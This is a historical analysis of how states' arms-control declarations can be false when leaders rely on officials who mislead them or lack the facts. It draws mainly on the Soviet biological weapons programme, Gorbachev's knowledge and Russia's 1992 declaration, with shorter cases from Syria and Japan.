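# False declarations by state bureaucracies whose leaders did not fully know

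## What a national declaration claims and who has to know it is true

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a state to other states or to an international body about its weapons, materials, facilities or activities. A certification is a narrower statement, signed by a responsible official, that people have followed a rule, and the signature is accepted in place of proof. Governments already exchange declarations about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they may one day have to certify to each other that people remain in control of their military AI. The leader who answers for such a statement has almost never seen the laboratories or counted the shells. He depends on officials, who may lie to him, leave things out or not know the facts themselves. A declaration can therefore be false because the leader ordered a lie or repeated one that officials told him.

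Syria under Bashar al-Assad comes close to being a case where the leader ordered the lie. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has reason to suspect another 100 sites, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and settled seven of them (OPCW, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors found a significant undeclared cache with the new government's help. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) counts more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW said Syria tried "to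 mislead the international community about the overall scope and scale" of its programme, as quoted in *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (Arab News). It seems beyond serious doubt that the state lied. Assad's personal role in ordering the lie is an inference, though an easy one to draw about a dictatorship in the middle of a civil war.

Japan shows how a leader could repeat a lie without knowing it. In 1960 Japan secretly agreed to let American ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons stop over on its territory, and its governments then denied for decades that the pact existed. Ryohei Murata, the top official at the Foreign Ministry from 1987 to 1989, told Kyodo News in *Deputies had ‘secret duty’ to tell boss of covert Japan-U.S. nuke pact* (2009) that he had learned of the pact from his predecessor, told two foreign ministers about it and passed it on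 to his successor, but had not told any prime minister himself. Only some prime ministers ever heard of it, including two whom the ministry regarded as trustworthy, according to another former official who spoke to Kyodo. A prime minister whom the ministry left out could have denied the pact in good faith, but Kyodo named nobody who did, so the case shows only that this was possible. The denials were also not declarations in the strict sense, because they were made to the Japanese parliament and public, and the other party to the pact knew the truth all along. A ministry panel acknowledged "a tacit agreement" in 2010 and judged the earlier governments dishonest, as The Japan Times reported in *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*.

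### What declarations are for, and who checks them

Other states want declarations because a list gives them something definite to check. Where a treaty has inspectors, they can count what is on the list, and anything found that is not on it is a problem, whatever the explanation. The amount of checking varies greatly between treaties.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material through a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards. Plant operators keep records of their uranium, thorium and plutonium, a national authority collects the figures, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. In its guidance for states, the IAEA compares the system to the way banks account for deposits and says that a declaration must be both correct and complete. It is correct if it accurately describes the types and quantities of the declared material,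 and complete if it includes all the material that the state should have declared.

Measurement can largely establish whether a declaration is correct. It helps much less with completeness, because uranium that was never recorded causes no discrepancy in the books. The agency's board affirmed in February 1992 that inspectors may also verify completeness, but their tools were limited. In 1997 the board therefore approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The work is still slow. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had drawn its "broader conclusion" (roughly, that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use) for 75 states by June 2026, and was still evaluating 63 more that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

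At the other extreme, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper by the BWC's four-person Implementation Support Unit, lists 189 member states. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, where any permanent member has a veto.

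In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send each other a confidence-building return every year in place of inspection. The return covers high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, legislation and vaccine plants. One part, Form F, covers past weapons and defence programmes. The most members to submit a return in a single year is 113, about three-fifths of the total. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, list low participation among the scheme's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and the lack of public access to many of them. Members have been negotiating over ways to strengthen the convention, but they had not agreed on their draft report when the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2026) described the talks.

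### From the laboratory to the cover form

The path of a BWC return is unusually easy to follow because the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published instructions for compiling one in its *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015).

A national declaration starts in a laboratory or a military unit, with somebody who knows what work was done there. Much depends on how that person describes the work, because Form F has separate headings for offensive and defensive programmes, and the same experiment can go under either. In its 1992 return, which the UN office adapts as a worked example, Britain listed trials at sea with live pathogens between 1948 and 1955 under defence, while conceding that they began when offensive research was also under way. That description may well be fair, but it concerns the purpose of the trials, which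 a reader in another country cannot test. Some work is never reported at all, because nobody wrote it up or because scientists did not tell their government, as South Korea said of laser experiments with uranium.

The UN office advises each relevant ministry to pick a "focal point", an official with access to the necessary information, who answers letters from the national contact point that compiles the return. But compartmentation restricts each secret to named people, so rank alone does not give access. A focal point who is not on the list for a programme can honestly but wrongly reply that the ministry has nothing to declare. Even a minister can be left uninformed, as in Japan's Foreign Ministry, where the officials who held the secret decided whether to tell their own minister.

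In the UN office's sample letters to particular ministries, the questions about biodefence and past weapons programmes go only to the ministry of defence. This is sensible because that ministry has the answers, but it also means that the body most likely to have run a forbidden programme reports whether there was one. This is an example of what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act and report as you want. The extreme case is a laboratory director who is protecting a budget and a career, and possibly hiding a crime, but an official who only wants to avoid an awkward conversation with his superior can do similar damage.

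The sample letter for use after the first year includes a reminder of the department's previous answer and a request to confirm that nothing has changed. This saves time, but a false "nothing to declare" can go uncorrected for years while departments send one-line confirmations, some written by people who took up their posts after the original answer and don't know it was wrong.

The contact point now merges the replies. Under the recommended timetable, the focal points meet in January, reminders go out in early February, a consolidated text is ready by mid-March, and the return goes to Geneva by 15 April. A drafting committee at this stage can notice when two ministries contradict each other, but not an omission that only one ministry could spot. Merging also loses detail. Form F calls for a summary of past activities, and whoever writes it has some freedom to decide whether a season of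 production trials is described as "research".

The cover form is completed last and serves as the signature. It has boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare", and lines for the date, the state and the national point of contact. It has no line for a minister, and the timetable has no step for a minister or head of government to read the text. A leader is more likely to give his own word later, when he assures a foreign counterpart that his country keeps the treaty. His briefing for that conversation will probably have come through the same ministries.

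A nuclear declaration takes a shorter route, from the plant operator to the national authority to the IAEA, which expects the authority to evaluate operators' figures before passing them on. The Additional Protocol lengthens this route because the authority may also have to collect information from other bodies, such as an education ministry that oversees university research. Involving more offices provides more complete information but also creates more points where some of it can be lost.

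A national declaration can be incomplete without anyone lying. Britain took two decades to correct an omission in its 1992 Form F, though its government had no apparent wish to hide anything. It amended the form in 2012, after reviews of old files at the National Archives revealed experiments from 1941 and 1942 with swine fever, rinderpest and other livestock diseases. The 1992 version had already disclosed five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, and Britain had no duty to report the wartime experiments because Form F formally covers only work since January 1946.

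### Four states of a leader's knowledge

Behind any false declaration, the leader's knowledge may have been in one of four states:

- He knew and lied. He had the facts and approved a statement that contradicted them.
- He chose not to ask. This is deliberate ignorance: he suspected what the answer would be and avoided the question, so as to be able to deny knowledge later.
- Officials misled him or told him only part. Somebody below him knew the truth and kept it back, or gave him a version too thin to act on.
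- He believed a statement that nobody at the top could check. Perhaps no one around him was lying. The knowledge sat too far down the hierarchy, or had passed out of living memory, as with Britain's wartime files.

A false statement is sincere if the person responsible for it believes it. A leader can make such a statement if officials misled him or if nobody around him could check it. If he chose not to ask whether it was true, it is sincere only in a generous sense, if at all.

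The same leader can move between these states of knowledge. He may hear half the story one year, decline to hear the rest the next, and knowingly approve a false declaration the year after. It is hardest to distinguish a leader whose officials kept the facts from him from one who preferred not to know, because in both cases officials say too little and the leader does not press them. The difference is whether he had a reason to press, such as a foreign complaint, a defector's account or a large budget line that nobody could explain.

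Other governments have practical reasons to care whether a leader lied or was misled. If he lied, the hidden programme is policy, and they will interpret his other actions accordingly. They can infer much less about his intentions from a programme that officials hid from him. The best response also differs. Showing the evidence privately to a misled leader may be the quickest way to shut the programme down, but a leader who ordered the lie would learn which buildings to clear before they could be inspected.

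A misled leader's next declaration is only as reliable as the officials who supply its contents, even if he never meant to deceive anyone. Until he replaces those officials or finds a way to check on them, that declaration deserves about as much trust as the last one. Foreign governments may accept his plea of ignorance because they want to keep dealing with him, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the plea was true.

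Undeclared anthrax is equally dangerous whether or not the president knows it exists. Article I of the BWC obliges the state never to develop or keep such weapons "in any circumstances", so a state that does is in breach even if its leader does not know.

### What counts as evidence that a leader knew

One good document can show that a leader knew, but showing that he did not know would require ruling out every conversation in which somebody might have told him. In practice, historians infer that he did not know from the lack of any record that he did.

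Papers addressed to the leader are usually the best evidence available of what he knew. One example is a letter about the Soviet biological weapons programme that Lev Zaikov, a member of the Politburo, sent to Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. Such a paper shows what somebody told the leader and when, but not whether he read or believed it, and the writer may have slanted the contents. Papers also disappear. Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the Japanese Foreign Ministry's treaties bureau, told parliament in 2010 that he had given his successor 58 documents on the nuclear pact, along with a list, according to The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010). The ministry's panel nevertheless found many key documents missing, and Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010) mentions a media report that somebody inside the ministry had ordered the disposal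 of some of them. The absence of papers that the leader saw from an archive is therefore only weak evidence that he was shown none.

Recordings and minutes of meetings show what people said in the leader's presence. If his officials fear him, they may have told him the very falsehood in question, so a tape can be excellent evidence of what he heard without being evidence of what was true. A leader who knows he is being recorded may also speak with later listeners in mind, and the conversation that mattered may have taken place in private after the meeting.

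Testimony depends heavily on what the witness stands to lose. Officials who may be blamed tend to remember that the leader approved everything, while leaders tend to remember that nobody told them. Murata is more believable than most witnesses because his account ran against his own side. He told Kyodo News, at first anonymously, that the government had been lying to its people, and he said he would rather not testify in parliament unless it compelled him.

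Memoirs have the same weakness, and they are also written with hindsight and without an interviewer to ask follow-up questions. In his 2008 memoir, Murata confirmed that the pact existed, but he did not explain how one vice minister passed the secret to the next until he gave interviews the following year.

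## Soviet biological weapons: what Gorbachev was told

The Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States, and when it ratified the treaty in 1975, it falsely announced that it had no biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. The programme outlasted Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985 to 1991 and pushed through deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces against his Defence Ministry's wishes. While he was in power, his government admitted only to defensive work in its confidence-building declarations under the convention.

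Much of the evidence about what officials told Gorbachev comes from Vitaly Katayev, a former aviation and rocket designer. He worked for the Central Committee from 1974 to 1991 and kept more than 10,000 pages of internal papers on the arms race, according to Hoffman (2011) in *The Dead Hand*. Hoffman had already published translations of eight of the papers on biological weapons in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The collection is now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, and the *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists work diaries that begin in 1974. The papers show which documents one staff member handled, but very little of what people told Gorbachev in person. The programme's own records remain secret. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that none of the officers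 who ran it has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

### Who ran the programme and who knew what it was for

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a state agency that officially existed to make medicines. Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in *Biohazard* that its main function was to develop and produce weapons. General V.I. Ogarkov set up its network of institutes in 1973. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) gives it 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year by the 1980s. Other laboratories belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities altogether, in addition to a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

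Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He told Urban that nobody had directly explained the institute's purpose to him, and that he worked it out from top-secret documents he received. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains to study how best to spread tularaemia and, from 1985, plague. Pasechnik said he learned only after leaving the country that this work broke a treaty.

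Most employees knew less than he did, because their superiors used layers of cover stories. Ordinary staff and people who lived nearby were told that an institute did civilian research, which was true of a small share of its work. Employees with more access were told that its real purpose was defence against biological attack. Only a small group knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 people out of 4,200 had that clearance.

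The claim that Soviet research was defensive was plausible because the country did have a defensive programme. A public health agency called the anti-plague system had led a defence effort code-named Project 5 since the 1960s. By the mid-1970s, according to Zilinskas's *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, it was also carrying out tasks for Ferment, the offensive programme. A scientist there could have told a foreign visitor in good faith that his work was purely defensive. It is hard to say how many believed it. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

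The 15th Directorate, a small department of the General Staff, sat above the institutes and ran the military side. The Military-Industrial Commission supervised the development of every Soviet weapon, from building the factory to the finished product. Lev Zaikov oversaw the defence industry as a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and Katayev was one of his senior aides. Officials called biological weapons "special problems" even in secret Central Committee papers.

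Compartmentation limited what each level knew about the others. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to learn about decisions at the top, as Zilinskas notes, and the men who made those decisions had no independent information about the laboratories. If Gorbachev wanted to know what was happening at Vector, he would naturally ask Zaikov. Zaikov would then ask the commission and the Defence Ministry, which had been running the programme and deceiving foreign governments about it.

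### The argument over Sverdlovsk

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, in a neighbourhood downwind of a military biological weapons facility, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, though some had good reason to know better. The health minister appears to have told the KGB within weeks that spores had escaped from the roof of a building. The United States did not believe the official explanation, and the Reagan administration made the outbreak one of its main grounds for accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty.

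The cover story came under new strain in late October 1989, when Pasechnik defected to Britain. Soviet officials realised that he could expose much of the programme and started preparing for questions, but at first none came. President George H.W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December, although the British had already shared Pasechnik's information with the United States.

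The earliest of the eight papers that Hoffman published is a draft reference note on Sverdlovsk dated 19 December 1989. According to the note, senior officials had discussed how to respond to continuing questions about the outbreak from people at home and abroad, and had decided to keep saying that the causes were natural. The note also contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved. So within two months of the defection, senior officials had considered changing the story and decided against it.

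The Foreign Ministry under Eduard Shevardnadze then tried to loosen the policy a little. On 5 January 1990 it circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people, proposing to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States. The draft used the word "accident" and invited further questions, though it was far from a confession.

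The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected strongly on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that the Soviet Union should exchange nothing with the Americans because an exchange would contradict all its earlier claims that it had never had biological weapons. His second argument did not depend on whether those claims were true, and it grew stronger with each year of denial. Yazov had not been minister in 1979 and may have been repeating what his generals told him about the accident. But he was writing to colleagues in a secret memorandum, where he did not need to keep up appearances for foreigners.

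The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it was removed from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft, since he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. Their complaint would make little sense if the country had no such weapons. One of the two was Katayev, who also preserved the evidence.

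None of these papers shows that Gorbachev followed the quarrel. If the resolution reached him in its final form, he would have seen no sign that the Foreign Ministry had wanted to say more.

### The protest of 14 May 1990 and Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a formal joint protest. One of the officials who received them was Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, whose detailed notes are among Katayev's papers. The ambassadors told him they had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

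Leitenberg, in his written testimony to the US Congress, dates the protest to mid-March, but this must be a slip. Hoffman dates the ambassadors' visit to 14 May, and Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev about biological weapons the next day. The notes for Shevardnadze's later meeting with the US Secretary of State, James Baker, refer to questions that the Americans had raised "in May and July". Leitenberg himself, in the same testimony, counts the Western approaches to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze from May 1990. The correct date also reflects slightly better on Gorbachev, because it means he did not ignore the protest for two months. Zaikov wrote at Gorbachev's request, so Gorbachev had asked for an explanation no later than the day after the protest.

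Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze was about three pages long. Its main admission was that by 1985 the Soviet Union had 12 "recipes", or preparations of disease agents ready to go into weapons, and the means for using them. Anyone who knew the treaty could see from this that the country had broken it. Zaikov also seems to have been roughly honest about the number, since by 1990, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents along with systems for delivering them.

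Zaikov was much less reliable on the programme's history. He dated its beginning to the 1950s, at three military institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Zilinskas traces it to a secret decree of 1928, and by the Second World War the Soviet Union had three open-air test sites. The Kirov institute had moved to that city during the battle of Stalingrad. Zaikov's informants may have started with the organisations that still existed. But the later date was also convenient, because it made the programme look like a response to the American one. Leitenberg points out that no other country had a biological weapons programme in 1928.

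Zaikov correctly dated the expansion under Brezhnev but gave a small number of organisations. He wrote that 12 joined the original three in 1971, which makes 15, whereas Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. The two counts may not cover the same things, since Leitenberg's includes production plants and supporting laboratories, but Gorbachev can hardly have learned from Zaikov's figures that the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

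A tally of finished recipes was also a poor guide to what the programme was doing by 1990. The programme's purpose after 1972 was to genetically engineer germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, but the weapons in stock still contained older, unmodified strains. The tally also didn't show how quickly the country could produce more weapons. According to Hoffman, the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of weaponised anthrax within eight months of an order from Moscow.

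Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing. This was false, because President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and the Americans had destroyed their stocks by 1972. The origin of the claim is less certain. Leitenberg describes an operation in which the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American programme had survived. The operation ran until the middle of 1971, and its disinformation may conceivably still have shaped what Gorbachev read 19 years later. Leitenberg doubts this because he has found no mention of the operation in the Central Committee papers he has seen, and no sign in his interviews with former officials that it had influenced them. Soviet intelligence also never identified a place in the United States where such work was going on. Hoffman treats the question as still open.

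Hoffman concludes that Zaikov put a very selective spin on the programme, and that Soviet officials were lying to each other, to their president and to the world. This seems right, but Zaikov did not hide from Gorbachev that the programme had produced weapons. He distorted its size, age and justification.

### What Soviet leaders said after the letter

On 16 May the Politburo approved instructions for Shevardnadze's talks with Baker, who was arriving that day. The *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) shows that the instructions were based on a note of 15 May from Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and others. Most of those who prepared the country's position for arms talks were therefore also concealing the weapons.

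Baker raised the subject during a sightseeing trip with Shevardnadze to the monastery town of Zagorsk. In the limousine, with only two interpreters present, he gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Shevardnadze's ministry had lost the argument over Sverdlovsk four months earlier, and Zaikov had just written to him about the programme. Zaikov's letter mentioned three military institutes, one of them in Zagorsk.

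The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat, the organisations under suspicion, wrote the Soviet denial in response to the May protest. Alibek delivered it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov reportedly answered, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

Gorbachev discussed the matter privately with Bush at Camp David on 2 June. Six days later the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told him that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons and was gravely concerned. Hoffman quotes him as replying, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." "Apparently" suggests that he was hearing about this for the first time, though he had received Zaikov's letter more than three weeks before. "Not quite in this direction" is very hard to reconcile with 12 recipes and the means for using them.

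In July Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper. The two men were to meet again near Lake Baikal on 1 August, and on 27 and 30 July a group of officials gathered in Zaikov's office to work out what Shevardnadze should say. They wrote his denial for him in advance. The sentence "We have no biological weapons" appears in their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and in the final talking points, *Biological weapons*.

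Some of the other wording is more careful. Shevardnadze was to say that nothing in the Soviet Union breached the convention "at the present time", which left out the previous 15 years. He was also to say that the political leadership had examined the issue, taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure strict compliance. A government that had always complied would not have needed such decisions, so an attentive listener could have taken this as a partial admission. But the statement about the present was untrue too, because research on new agents had never stopped. The programme continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it.

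The talking points also contained real concessions. Shevardnadze could offer visits to any biological facility the Americans had named in their memorandum, and could invite American scientists to work at those sites the same year. The offer excluded facilities the Americans had not named, but it was still risky for a government with something to hide. Some officials in Zaikov's office may have trusted the institutes to maintain their cover stories.

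Shevardnadze later came close to admitting what he had done. He wrote in his memoirs that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

### How much did Gorbachev know?

In *Planning a Plague* (1993), Newsweek asked whether Gorbachev had known about the programme and lied to Western leaders, or whether his military had hidden it from him. There is evidence for both, and both can be true.

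The strongest sign that officials deceived Gorbachev is Zaikov's letter, which gave too late a starting date for the Soviet programme, undercounted its facilities and described an American programme that did not exist. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Hoffman lists as one possible explanation for Gorbachev's conduct that the military promised him a shutdown and did not carry it out. If he believed such a promise, he could have said, more or less sincerely, that the country did not currently have biological weapons. But this would not excuse his answer to Thatcher, which implied that the facilities had been working on something else. Nor does it change the central fact that a member of his Politburo had told him about the weapons in writing.

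Gorbachev may have known about the biological weapons programme for years. Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents refer to it as the "special problems" as early as November 1986. The Soviet Union was then negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that might bring foreign inspectors into its plants, and the proposal was to destroy the stocks of biological weapons while keeping the rest of the programme. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The military would not have lost much by giving up the stocks, since the programme could, according to a secret CIA estimate, produce enough agent for weapons within months of starting production.

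The Politburo was still interested in biological weapons in 1989. On 27 July, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission that they were the poor man's atom bomb. Katayev's notes of the talk, which Hoffman reproduces, list comparative prices of 2,000 dollars for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and 1 for biological. Kalinin was promoting an active programme, and the politicians were free to ask him about it.

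Because Gorbachev headed the Politburo throughout this period, it seems unlikely that his colleagues could discuss destroying a secret arsenal over three years without his hearing that it existed. But this is only an inference from his position. A commission is not the full Politburo, and Kalinin's talk is not evidence of what Gorbachev heard. Hoffman, who has worked through Katayev's papers, says that Gorbachev's role before 15 May 1990 is unclear. Leitenberg writes that the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme, but he is discussing Gorbachev's denials from May 1990 onwards, so this does not settle what Gorbachev knew in 1986.

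Even if Gorbachev did know earlier, he may not have been content to let the work continue. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) say in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that he tried to end it, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. The plan to destroy the stocks could have been such an attempt, or a way of cleaning up before inspectors arrived. Hoffman's other possible explanations include that the military wanted a strategic reserve and that Gorbachev wanted a possible counter to the American missile defence plan, but neither has much documentary support.

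The papers best fit an account in which Gorbachev learned part of the truth by May 1990 at the latest and did not force officials to disclose the rest. He asked for an explanation, and Zaikov gave him a short and slanted one. He had plenty of reasons to press for more. By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed him or Shevardnadze about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to Urban, Gorbachev's usual answer until the attempted coup of August 1991 was that he would look into it. Urban found it hard to believe that he had not demanded and received explanations after so many complaints. Gorbachev may have demanded them and received more slanted answers. None of the papers Hoffman has published from Katayev's collection shows him sending an investigator of his own, though such an order might well not have passed through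 Katayev's office.

Gorbachev had understandable reasons not to push. In these months the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, Germany was reuniting, Moscow was short of food, the Baltic republics were demanding independence and Yeltsin was becoming a rival. Gorbachev was also moving closer to the hardliners, and breaking up a favoured military programme would have risked their support. The government had admitted in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke another treaty, so a confession was possible. But admitting to a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees would have been far more embarrassing, particularly for a leader who had built his reputation abroad on openness.

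Gorbachev therefore probably knew before May 1990 that his country had biological weapons, though this is not proven. His denials from 15 May onwards were not sincere, except perhaps insofar as he believed the weapons were already gone. He could still have been badly misinformed about the size of the programme, and have honestly believed that the Americans had one too.

Whatever Gorbachev knew, three other senior Soviet leaders knowingly took part in the concealment. Zaikov supervised the defence industry, wrote the misleading letter to Gorbachev and hosted the meetings where the August denial was drafted. Yazov blocked even a limited exchange of information. Shevardnadze's ministry had wanted to disclose a little more, but he accepted the cover-up and repeated the false account to Baker. Any of the three could have told Gorbachev more than Zaikov's letter did.

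### The visits of January 1991

Shevardnadze had offered to receive American specialists before the end of 1990, but the two sides spent the rest of the year negotiating the terms. The KGB later told Russian investigators that during these talks, on 4 December 1990, the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, had decided to destroy the documents on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The decision was titled "On work on special issues".

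British and American experts first visited the Soviet biological complex in January 1991. Their hosts maintained that the work was peaceful or defensive, but the visitors' governments had spent months debriefing Pasechnik and had a good idea of what to look for. His own institute, for example, had an explosive chamber and rooms for testing aerosols, which a maker of medicines would have little reason to build. Hoffman reports that the experts left more suspicious than before that a massive germ warfare programme existed.

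Baker raised the matter with Gorbachev again on 15 March 1991 and told him that the Soviet programme was colossal. According to Hoffman, Gorbachev asked, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Baker said that the Americans did not think so.

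## Russia in 1992: a president's admission and the declaration his officials wrote

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia inherited both the biological weapons programme and the treaty that forbade it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said publicly, as Gorbachev never had, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas recounts that Yeltsin also ordered it to stop.

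Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the admission from Yeltsin at the start of his time in office. The officers who had run the programme advised him in January to continue it, but he promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish it and dismiss them. He therefore knew that the programme existed and that the military wanted to keep it. The Russian side later said the violations had lasted until March 1992, so Russia was breaking the treaty during Yeltsin's first months as leader of an independent country.

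Yeltsin was the regional Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when anthrax broke out there in 1979. In May 1992 he told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. His officials were still disputing this in September.

### The people Yeltsin put in charge

On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin signed a decree on Russia's obligations under the convention. Britain and the United States had passed laws against offensive biological work after signing the treaty, but the Soviet Union had ratified it without doing so. The decree banned such work until parliament could pass a law, and it made a new presidential committee on chemical and biological weapons responsible for enforcing the treaty.

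The committee's chairman, Anatoly Kuntsevich, was a general and chemist who had run the chemical weapons institute at Shikhany for ten years. He described his job that September in a newspaper interview, which JPRS (1992), an American government translation service, published in English. The committee could monitor the ministries of defence, industry and health, two of which had run parts of the programme.

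There was a reasonable case for choosing a weapons scientist, because an outsider would not have known which laboratories to ask about. Kuntsevich made a similar argument about destroying chemical weapons, which he wanted to leave "exclusively in the hands of professionals". But an insider would also know which places to avoid, and there is no sign that Yeltsin had anyone independent to check on Kuntsevich. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the head of Russia's election commission told journalists a few years later that the security service was investigating Kuntsevich for smuggling 1,760 pounds of toxic military substances to the Middle East. This was only an allegation, and it concerned chemicals, but if it was true, Yeltsin had made a very bad choice.

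The Defence Ministry dissolved the 15th Directorate, which had run the military side of the programme, and set up a biological defence department in its place. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who headed the new department, said in an interview in the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest* (1999) that he had 30 officers, eight of them biologists, and that a small part of the old directorate's staff made up the department's core. He insisted that all of them had only ever worked on defence. That may be true of some, but "defence" was also the cover story the old programme gave its own employees.

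Even less changed at Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency. The journalist V. Umnov reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda on 19 September 1992, in an article JPRS also translated, that about 150 managers still worked under a general in the same Moscow mansion. They still had a mobilisation department, which would plan a switch to weapons production in wartime.

Umnov added that the agency was receiving public money, some of it in hard currency, under parliamentary resolution 3244-1 of July 1992. VERTIC's *Criminal Code* lists the resolution under a title about "ensuring fulfilment of international obligations" on chemical and other weapons. So a disarmament measure was helping to fund the organisation that had hidden the weapons work. Paying weapons scientists for other work is a normal part of disarmament, and probably a wise one, but here the old managers kept control of the institutes.

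### What the officials conceded

Russia submitted its confidence-building return in 1992, including Form F on past programmes. The procedure did not require Yeltsin to read it. In mid-September the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta summarised the official version, in which the programmes began in 1946 and consisted of "so-called offensive research". Kuntsevich gave a fuller version in his interview a week later. The return was probably no franker than the interview, since the Americans and British had by then got Russia to promise to clarify Form F.

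The starting date was 18 years too late, though this may be innocent, because Form F asks about nothing earlier.

Kuntsevich admitted that research, testing and production had all continued after ratification in 1975, and that scientists had developed ways to deliver disease agents by aircraft and missile. He placed the work at one institute in St Petersburg and at military facilities in Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad, with a test site in the Aral Sea. Zaikov had mentioned the same three military facilities in a secret letter to Gorbachev in 1990, before two of the cities were renamed. That letter was misleading, but in it Zaikov also admitted to 12 other organisations and 12 finished recipes, which Kuntsevich did not disclose to the public in 1992.

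The declaration left out most of the civilian side. American officials regarded Russia's failure to submit a detailed report on Biopreparat as the most serious breach of its obligations, according to an Izvestiya article that Umnov quoted. The omission could hardly have fooled them, since Pasechnik had run a Biopreparat institute and Western experts had toured the complex in January 1991. Pasechnik's former colleague Alibek, who knew far more, defected in the autumn of 1992, according to the University of Maryland (2013). It seems more likely that Russian officials were protecting an agency that still existed, employed their friends and wanted government money.

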